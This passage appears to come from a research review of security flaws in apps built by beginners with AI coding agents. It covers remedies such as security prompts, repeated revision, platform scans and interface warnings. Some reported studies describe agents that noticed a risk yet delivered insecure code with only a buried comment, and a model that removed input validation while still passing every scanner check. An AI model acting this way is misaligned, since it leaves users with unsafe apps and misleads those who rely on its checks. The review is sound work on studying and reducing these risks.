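To test whether the lesson works, the teacher could randomly choose half the students to take it only after the final task. The main result would be the shares of flawed and secure suggestions that each group accepts. A useful lesson would reduce acceptance of flawed suggestions more than acceptance of secure ones.

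For a single flawed suggestion per student, the approximate number of students needed in each group is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares who accept the flaw without and with the lesson. The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual significance level. If the lesson reduced acceptance from 95% to 75%, each group would need about 46 students. A reduction to 85% would require about 137 per group. In Virginia Tech's course, 272 students completed both surveys, so a trial of this size is realistic for a large university course. Students in the two groups might talk to each other, which would make the lesson's effect look smaller.

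Even a successful lesson would reach only people who take a course. A shop owner who makes apps by typing requests into an app builder may never have a teacher, so any security advice would have to come from the tool.

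## Do security prompts, safer defaults and scans reduce flaws?

A shop owner who builds an app alone is unlikely to study security, but changes to the request, the coding agent or the publishing platform could partly make up for that. In experiments, better requests and security-focused agents have reduced flaws by a third to just over half. Automatic scans also help, but the quickest ones skip entire categories of flaws. Nobody seems to have tested any of these remedies on beginners who publish real apps.

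### Asking for security at the start

Andročec's 400 web applications, mentioned earlier, came from two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex running GPT-5.5. Each agent built 100 kinds of application twice, once from a plain request and once from the same request with a paragraph of security instructions added. These included keeping visitors' text out of database commands, hashing passwords, letting users act only on their own records and keeping secrets out of the code.

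A "finding" in this experiment is a scanner report that remained after Andročec merged duplicates and set aside likely false alarms (832 of 7,553 reports). Nobody checked whether an attacker could exploit these findings.

| | Plain request (200 apps) | With security paragraph (200 apps) |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per application | 20.1 | 13.5 |
| High-severity findings in the apps' own code | 103 | 54 |
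| High-severity warnings about outside packages | 198 | 344 |
| Outside packages each app declared | about 3 | about 6 |

The paragraph reduced findings by 35% with Claude Code and 31% with Codex, after adjusting for the type of application. Much of the drop came from routine protections, such as safer cookie settings and headers that control how a browser handles a page. But high-severity findings in the apps' own code also fell by nearly half.

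The warnings about packages rose because the agents installed more software to meet the security requirements. Some added login packages to applications that had no users. Three packages, including one for storing sessions and one for hashing passwords, accounted for all the high-severity warnings from newly added packages. These warnings concerned the tools that build the packages, so many may pose little danger to a running app. Twelve applications used alternatives to these packages and had no such warnings, which suggests that the paragraph should also name suitable packages. But the agents chose the alternatives themselves, so this needs a proper test.

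Every application had at least three findings, with or without the paragraph. The share of applications with any finding would therefore show no improvement, even though applications with the paragraph had far fewer problems.

In an earlier study, *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026), Claude Code built six applications, each in a plain version and a security version. Andročec checked the 85 candidate findings by hand and confirmed 75, of which 51 were in the plain versions and 24 in the security versions. All 13 critical and high-severity flaws were in the plain versions.

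The worst flaw was in a task-list app that signed its login tokens with a secret written into the code. Anyone who knew the secret could pose as any user. Manual testing confirmed that this attack worked, which no scanner had demonstrated. The scanners' most serious alert, for SQL injection, was a false alarm.

The security version had fewer findings in all six pairs. If the security paragraph made no difference, there would be only about a 3% chance of all six pairs differing in the same direction. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the agent built each version only once and one person judged every finding. Andročec also designed the applications around the same broad categories of weakness that the security paragraph covered.

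Security prompts have not always worked. Zhao and colleagues found that hints about likely flaws did little to help agents that added features to existing projects. Andročec suggests that a security paragraph helps most when an agent is starting from scratch and still has to choose its defaults. Most beginners' apps start this way, but the paragraph may help less with features added later.

The larger obstacle is that beginners seldom know to ask for secure code. Even the professionals in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment rarely did. A beginner could paste Andročec's paragraph into a prompt without understanding it, but would first have to know to look for one. Toolmakers could avoid this problem by adding such a paragraph to every request.

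### Asking for a review afterwards

Mousavi and colleagues also tested what would have happened if more developers had asked Copilot about security. They added one message to 38 of the saved conversations: "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices."

Copilot's success depended heavily on the flaw. It corrected 13 of the 14 programs that used an outdated encryption protocol or left the version unspecified. It added the missing check of the server's name in only 42% of cases. In 45% of the others, it recommended something relevant but did not put it in the code, so roughly a third of the programs got neither a repair nor a useful warning. For the Gmail task, Copilot never mentioned the missing random value or the missing safeguard against intercepted login codes.

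A recommendation is also easy to ignore. One developer asked for a security review during the experiment, received advice about storing credentials safely, and finished the task without following it. A beginner may not realise that they still need to act on such advice.

### Do repeated changes add flaws?

People who build software by chatting with an AI rarely stop at one request. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) tested what happens when a model keeps changing the same program. They started with ten C and Java programs in which scanners and expert reviewers had found no flaws. GPT-4o revised each program ten times, and nobody corrected the code between rounds. The researchers did this with each of four kinds of request, producing 400 versions.

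| What each request asked for | Flaws found over ten rounds | Critical flaws |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| More speed or less memory use | 124 | 37 |
| General improvement | 67 | 14 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |

Programs averaged 2.1 flaws after the first round and 6.2 in the last three. In one case, the researchers asked only for general improvements to a program that queried its database safely. By the second round, GPT-4o had removed the query's placeholders, and by the fourth it was building the query by joining strings, as in the flawed version of the orders search.

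The paper's best-known figure is a 37.6% rise in critical flaws after five rounds. The starting programs had no known flaws, so the rise must be measured from a later round, but the paper doesn't identify which one.

The programs started with no flaws, so the design could not have shown an overall improvement. Flaws also rose as the programs became more complex, and human programmers who added the same features might have introduced flaws too. Still, the test resembles vibe coding quite closely, since someone who accepts every change doesn't correct the code between rounds either. Requests for new features produced the most flaws, and beginners probably make this kind of request most often.

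Revision can help when code already has flaws and the model looks specifically for them. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), five models reviewed the security of their own code in three rounds. The share of secure programs rose from 70.7% to 79.4%, with most of the gain in the first round. A single security review may therefore be worthwhile, although ten rounds of general changes add risk.

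Somewhat newer models still make programs less secure when revising them, but perhaps less often. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 24 programs ten times under four kinds of request. A scanner found more critical or high-severity flaws at the end than at the start in 10.5% of revision sequences with GPT-5 Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. The paper's figure of 43.7% for GPT-4o counts flaws of every severity, so it can't be used to measure how much newer models have improved. No published study seems to have repeated the test with the strongest models of late 2026.

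### Which changes to the agent help?

Deng and colleagues compared changes to the request, the model and the harness in one experiment. They chose 70 of the flaws from their audit of published apps, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. The basic setup used GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model, and a short request of the kind a non-expert might write. They changed one thing at a time and ran each version three times per flaw, for 1,680 runs.

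| Change to the basic setup | Runs in which the flaw came back (of 210) |
|---|---|
| None | 54 (25.7%) |
| Request says the code should be ready for production | 23 (11.0%) |
| Harness includes a set of security instructions | 25 (11.9%) |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 48 (22.9%) |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 50 (23.8%) |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 (26.2%) |
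| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 (39.5%) |
| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 96 (45.7%) |

Asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate, which is the most encouraging result for beginners because it takes no knowledge of security. The security instructions in the harness did about as well, and a toolmaker could include them for everyone. A general request to review the changes barely helped. Mousavi and colleagues' message, which did mention security, led Copilot to make more repairs, though the two experiments used different models and tasks.

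Detailed technical instructions nearly doubled the rate. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed them so literally that it used less of its own judgement about security. A beginner who has a chatbot write a detailed specification could have the same problem, though nobody has tested that.

In 90 of the 434 runs that reintroduced a flaw, the agent had recognised the risk. It often left a comment or a warning but delivered the insecure code anyway. Someone who never reads the code will miss the comment. Deng and colleagues recommend preventing the agent from finishing while a risk is unresolved, which would take the decision away from the beginner.

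Results also varied across three identical runs in 22% of the combinations of flaw and setup, so a request that produced secure code once may not do so again.

These percentages apply to one known flaw at a time. If an app had six places where such a flaw could appear, and the risks were again independent, the expected number of flaws would fall by more than half, from 1.5 with the basic setup to 0.7 with the production-ready request. The chance of at least one flaw would fall less, from about 83% to 50%.

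### Repairing code before the user sees it

An automatic system can also scan the code, have a model repair it and scan it again before anyone uses it. Surikov built such a system and tested it on the 26 short Python requests described earlier. A second copy of the model reviews each program, and the system adds information about known attacks and recommended defences. The first copy then rewrites the code, and two static analysis tools check the result.

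Having the models repair their first drafts reduced the average number of static analysis findings per program by 42%. The reduction was 57% when the models also saw the findings from those drafts. Between 65% and 75% of programs then had no findings, depending on the model, compared with 31% to 54% before the repairs.

The 57% may be too favourable because the same tools guided the repairs and judged the results. The 42% does not have this problem, but neither figure covers flaws the tools cannot detect, such as many mistakes in login rules. Surikov did not test whether the repaired programs still worked, so a model could have removed a finding by breaking the feature. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs also introduced a new type of finding, which is a good reason to scan again after every repair.

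The system requires no work from the beginner, who could just receive the repaired code. But if a finding remains after the repair, someone has to decide whether it is a false alarm.

### What the platforms check before publishing

Lovable (2026) announced on 1 June that it would automatically scan every app before publication, in about 10 to 15 seconds. According to its documentation, the checks cover the database's access rules, packages with known flaws, and tools that the app offers to AI assistants without a login. They should therefore flag the orders table from the earlier example if it has no row-level rules or if a rule gives everyone access. This improves on 2025, when sites went online with such tables exposed.

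The automatic checks do not examine the app's own code, so they would miss a faulty file-path check or a page that accepts visitors' input without checking it. A second, deeper scan looks for these problems. It is free and usually takes 3 to 13 minutes, according to Lovable's *Security view*, but on most plans the owner has to start it. Owners can also publish despite critical findings unless the workspace blocks this, and blocking is on by default only in new Enterprise workspaces.

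Replit has a similar arrangement. When Replit (2025) introduced its pre-publication scan, users could switch it on or off. Replit's *Project Security Center* now also describes a light check that searches files changed by the agent for common insecure patterns and secrets. A setting determines whether a critical finding blocks publication. Replit's *Agent security scans* describes the full review, which maps how data moves through the app and combines static analysis with a model's judgement. Only paying users can run it, and Replit warns that it is not a complete security review.

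The main coding agents differ in how much the user has to do:

- GitHub runs static analysis on its Copilot agent's code and checks it for vulnerable packages and exposed secrets. These checks are free and on by default, according to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026). GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) extended them to Claude and Codex when they work on GitHub. The agent tries to repair what the checks find. GitHub also requires a human to review and merge the Copilot agent's work, but for someone working alone, that human is the beginner.
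- Claude Code has a security review command, which the user must know to type. Anthropic's *Automated Security Reviews in Claude Code* also explains how to have every proposed change on GitHub reviewed, which requires some installation.
- OpenAI's Codex Security ranks likely flaws and then tries to reproduce each one in an isolated copy of the project. The first scan can take several hours.

Reproducing a flaw should reduce false alarms, which are a particular problem for people who cannot recognise them. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that false alarms fell by more than 50% during testing, but without the starting rate, users can't tell how many of the warnings are still false. The documentation from Lovable and Replit gives no false-alarm rate.

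Beginners can act on many of these warnings without understanding the code. Lovable explains in plain language what could happen and offers a "Try to fix" button. Users get ten free fixes, each of which becomes available again after 24 hours. Lovable can also repair some findings automatically, but this uses paid credits.

Some warnings still require a decision that only the owner can make. A rule that lets everyone read a table is right for a shop's product list but wrong for its orders. Lovable lets the owner dismiss a warning as intended, and a beginner who wants to publish may do that for the wrong table. Clicking the repair button might instead hide the product list from customers, though the owner would at least notice that mistake.

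No independent study seems to have measured how many flaws these platform checks keep out of published apps. Comparing Lovable apps from before and after June 2026 would be a start, though the models also changed over that time.

### Does a passed scan create false confidence?

Lovable displays "No issues found" when a scan finds nothing, although its documentation says the scanner cannot catch every risk. A beginner could easily read the message as proof that the app is safe. Suppose 60 of 100 apps have a flaw, and a scan flags half of the flawed ones and none of the sound ones. Of the 70 apps that pass, 30 (43%) are still flawed.

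No published experiment seems to have tested whether people check their code less after a passed scan. The closest test involved only models. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 Nano revise programs in 96 sequences and rejected every change that caused new scanner findings. The scanner then detected no deterioration, but a separate model reviewing the code found more hidden security problems at the end than at the start in 20 of the sequences, compared with 12 when the researchers rejected nothing. For instance, when asked to simplify a program, a model deleted the function that checked users' input, and the scanner did not flag the deletion.

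Chen and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a passed scan as sufficient and attempt riskier changes. The evidence for this is weak. A gap of 20 to 12 would arise by chance about 12% of the time, and the number was 12 again when changes had to pass both a scan and functional tests. The experiment does show that code can lose its defences and still pass every scan.

False confidence would probably do less harm with beginners than with professionals, because beginners catch fewer flaws on their own. Suppose a scan catches 50 of 100 flaws, and people who use it stop looking for flaws themselves. The number of missed flaws would fall from 90 to 50 for a beginner who would have caught 10 unaided, but rise from 40 to 50 for a professional who would have caught 60.

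A passed scan could also make beginners more willing to publish. Suppose they publish 11% of their projects without a scan and 22% with one. Without scans, they would publish 11 of every 100 flawed projects. If scanning led them to repair 50 of those 100, they would publish 22% of the other 50, which is also 11. Scanning would then not have reduced the number of flawed apps in use.

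## Can an interface make people check the right code?

A scan leaves some decisions to the person, and an interface can be designed to make that person look harder at the code that needs it. Researchers have tried highlighting doubtful code, making people think before they accept a suggestion, and warning them about a specific danger. They have tested warnings on a real security flaw, but the other two methods only on ordinary errors, correct code, or choices unrelated to code.

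### How a warning can cut flaws without improving judgement

Suppose an assistant offers a beginner 100 pieces of code, 70 sound and 30 flawed, and the beginner accepts 90% of each. The toolmaker then tries two warnings, a general one that appears beside every suggestion and a targeted one that appears mostly beside flawed code.

| | No warning | General warning | Targeted warning |
|---|---|---|---|
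| Sound code accepted | 63 of 70 (90%) | 42 of 70 (60%) | 56 of 70 (80%) |
| Flawed code accepted | 27 of 30 (90%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Difference between the two rates | 0 points | 0 points | 40 points |
| Flawed share of accepted code | 30% | 30% | 18% |

The general warning cuts the number of accepted flaws by a third, but a beginner could get the same reduction by discarding every third accepted piece of code unread. A study that counted only flaws would still make the warning look like a success.

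The general warning wouldn't make the finished app safer either. Someone who rejects a piece of code still wants the feature, so they ask again until they accept something. If the new attempts are flawed as often as the old ones, an app with ten features will have three flawed ones on average with or without the general warning, and fewer than two with the targeted warning.

### Highlighting the code most likely to need editing

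In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of choosing which parts of AI-written code to highlight. A language model writes code in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each. "Probability highlights" marked the tokens to which the model had given the lowest probabilities. "Edit highlights" marked the tokens that programmers were most likely to change. To find these, the researchers had six other programmers repair the same code for each task beforehand, then marked the tokens that at least four of the six had edited.

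The 30 participants worked at a large technology company, and half had used Python for more than five years. They did three short tasks, one with each type of highlight and one with none, and had up to ten minutes for each. Every task started from code written by OpenAI's Codex that contained mistakes.

| | No highlights | Probability highlights | Edit highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
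| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

People were significantly faster with edit highlights than with probability highlights, but the differences in tests passed could be due to chance (p = 0.145).

The edit highlights also changed which code people edited. People left 35% of the highlighted tokens alone, compared with 54% of the same tokens without highlighting. The published averages imply that they left about 87% of the other tokens alone in both cases. So the highlights seem to have drawn extra edits to the faulty code without making people suspicious of the rest, as a targeted warning should.

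Probability highlights barely changed what people edited. A model gives a token a low probability whenever there are several reasonable ways to continue, such as when naming a new variable. In one task, the highlights fell on correct words such as `if` and `return` and missed the extra zero that made the program fail. One participant decided the highlights were noise and ignored them. A model can also give wrong code a high probability. This is a particular worry for security because its training data contains many database queries built by joining strings, so it may write another one with high probability throughout.

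Edit highlights might miss such a query too. In the experiment, the researchers already had repairs of the same code, but a commercial tool would have to predict edits to new code from its users' past edits. If those users rarely repaired security flaws, the tool would learn to leave such flaws unmarked.

People may even assume that code without a highlight is correct. In the task with the extra zero, deleting the highlighted zero was enough to pass every test, but the program still mishandled one unusual input. Three of the nine people with edit highlights submitted this version, compared with two of the 11 without highlights. These numbers are too small to show that the highlights misled anyone, though the people who had them submitted the faulty version sooner, after 6.8 minutes instead of 7.5.

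### Making people think before they accept

Another approach is to delay the AI's answer or make the person do some work first. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists interrupt hasty decisions.

The best evidence that an interface can reduce over-reliance on AI comes from a study of food choices. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave advice, which was wrong for a quarter of the meals. Some people saw the advice and an explanation at once. Others had to choose an ingredient themselves before seeing the advice, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

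When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who first had to choose, click or wait. But both groups identified the right ingredient about equally often over all the meals (56% and 57%), so the second group must also have rejected more good advice. These averages imply that the first group accepted about 72% of good advice and the second about 67%. The second group was therefore more cautious, but also better at telling good advice from bad, accepting good advice more often than bad by roughly 19 points, compared with 8 in the first group.

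Across all the meals, both groups did better than people with no AI, who found the right ingredient 42% of the time. But when the advice was wrong, people who had to choose, click or wait were right 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had seen no advice. These requirements also made the system seem more complex, with an average rating of 2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 when the advice appeared at once. The study took about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether the effect would last through a month of daily use.

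Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to programming in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*. They built seven designs that made students work with the AI's code before they could use it, for instance by putting shuffled lines in order or answering questions about them. The most promising design in a first study of 82 students hid the code and asked what each step should do, then revealed the matching line. On later tasks without AI, students who had used this design averaged 58 out of 100, compared with 32 for those who had simply received the code. With 10 or 11 students per design, the gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.058, before any correction for testing seven designs).

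It also disappeared in a second study, in which 42 students each tried an ordinary display, an improved version of these guided steps, and a design that made them predict the values of variables as the program ran.

| | Ordinary display | Guided steps | Predicting values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time with the AI's code | 8 minutes | 14 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Average score on later tasks without AI | 58 | 55 | 64 |
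| Correlation between confidence and score | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

The scores did not differ significantly. Kazemitabaar and colleagues emphasise that students judged their own ability more accurately after the guided steps. But the difference between correlations of 0.26 and 0.16 could easily be due to chance in a study of this size, and the evidence for the extra time is much stronger.

Neither study can show whether these designs make students reject flawed code, because the AI's solutions were always correct. One design, the most similar to a security review, did insert three or four errors for students to find. It left students far more frustrated than the ordinary display did (73 versus 47 out of 100), and several said the errors confused them, even though they had been told to look for mistakes.

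Explaining code may not help much with some security flaws. In the earlier orders example, a beginner could correctly explain that the page requests the logged-in customer's orders, but the database would still lack its access rule.

### Warnings about a specific danger

The most relevant test of warnings used a rigged assistant, much like the one Park and colleagues gave their students. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) asked 76 freelance developers to write code that stores users' passwords. The assistant, which looked like ChatGPT, suggested MD5, an outdated way of scrambling passwords. MD5 is so fast to compute that an attacker who steals the database can try huge numbers of guesses. The researchers tested security prompts, warnings that the AI's suggestion was insecure, and official guidelines on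 password storage.

These measures made developers more aware of security, but 32% of those notified about the insecure suggestion still accepted a weak solution, wrongly and often confidently believing it was secure. That share is far lower than in Park and colleagues' class, where students got no warning and nearly all submitted the flaws, but the people and tasks differed too much for a fair comparison. The result also doesn't show whether such warnings would put people off secure code, because the assistant suggested an insecure method.

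A reminder can also help. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) gave 80 freelancers a similar password task and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group could work as they liked, and the other three had to use AI, store the password securely, or do both. The request for secure storage significantly improved security, and it worked just as well for people who also had to use AI. The researchers put the request in the task description, but a tool could show it whenever someone asks for a registration page.

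Reminding people of a specific danger seems more promising than telling them that security matters in general, which rarely changed their prompts in the earlier experiments. A specific reminder gives them something to ask the assistant for, but it covers only the danger it mentions, so someone who stores passwords properly may still leave the orders table open to everyone.

Bappy and colleagues propose that tools ask users to confirm their security requirements before writing sensitive code, then show warnings beside risky lines. They did not test these designs. A good test would need a neutral message for comparison, because text unrelated to security can also change what people accept. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) studied 173 programmers and found that adding AI-written comments to suggested JavaScript changed how much of it they adopted, regardless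 of their expertise.

### Approving a whole change, or only the finished app

All these experiments used short pieces of code. A coding agent may change many files before it prompts the user for approval. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a different approval screen makes people reject insecure changes.

Developers already find such changes hard to review. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) felt distant from code they had not written. When an agent fixed one problem, they felt they had to reread everything in case it had changed something else. Agents also ask permission to take actions, such as running a command, and the effects may never appear in the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers know little about whether people who review code carefully are equally careful about these actions.

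More frequent questions might make people less careful. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes by coding agents in public projects. The share they approved rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so a general increase in leniency doesn't explain the rise.

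They also wrote fewer comments on the code, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that they were inspecting it less. But the agents may have improved during those seven months, leaving reviewers fewer problems to comment on. The study did not measure the quality of the code, so it can't show whether the extra approvals were mistakes. If habit explains them, a warning that works in a one-hour experiment could stop working once people have seen it many times.

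Many users would prefer fewer interruptions. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 people, nearly all of them experienced programmers. Eleven wanted an agent to check in at important milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Ten of the 21 named security vulnerabilities among their main concerns.

A better summary could also make each approval more useful. In *Rasoi*, Sahni (2026) tested a visual map of the parts and connections that an agent adds, changes or removes. Twelve developers used it on their own projects for a week, and it helped them notice unexpected restructuring and see whether the agent had gone beyond the request. A beginner might find such a map easier to read than code, but it shows how a program's structure changes, so it probably wouldn't reveal that an access rule was never written.

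### What if the person cannot recognise the flaw?

The main objection to all these designs is that looking at a flaw does not help someone who can't see what is wrong. Even among Vasconcelos and colleagues' programmers, one complained that a highlight did not show whether to delete the code or add to it. In the earlier invented example, a student who looked at every flaw would recognise only 30% of them and fix only 27% of all the flaws.

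An interface can avoid this problem by sending suspicious code to a scanner or another reviewer instead of asking the student to judge it. Suppose the reviewer catches half of all flaws, whatever the student does. If the student still looked for security problems only 20% of the time, they would together catch about 53% of flaws, nearly twice as many as the student could catch alone with a perfect highlight. The real figure would be lower if the reviewer and the student often caught the same flaws.

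The reviewer could be another AI agent. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), an agent checks a proposed change for security failures, starting with the changed functions and following the code connected to them. A second model then compares the agent's report with the known flaw and gives no credit for finding a different bug nearby or only pointing to the right place. This strict marking suits beginners, who could not tell a nearly correct report from a correct one.

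The beginner would still have to decide who should be able to see what. An interface could ask about this without showing any code, by displaying what a stranger can read when they open the app. A shop owner who sees a customer's order there can realise something is wrong without knowing what row-level security is. No published study seems to have tested this with beginners. A fair trial would include an exposed orders table and a product list meant to be public, to check whether owners restrict access to the first and leave the second open.
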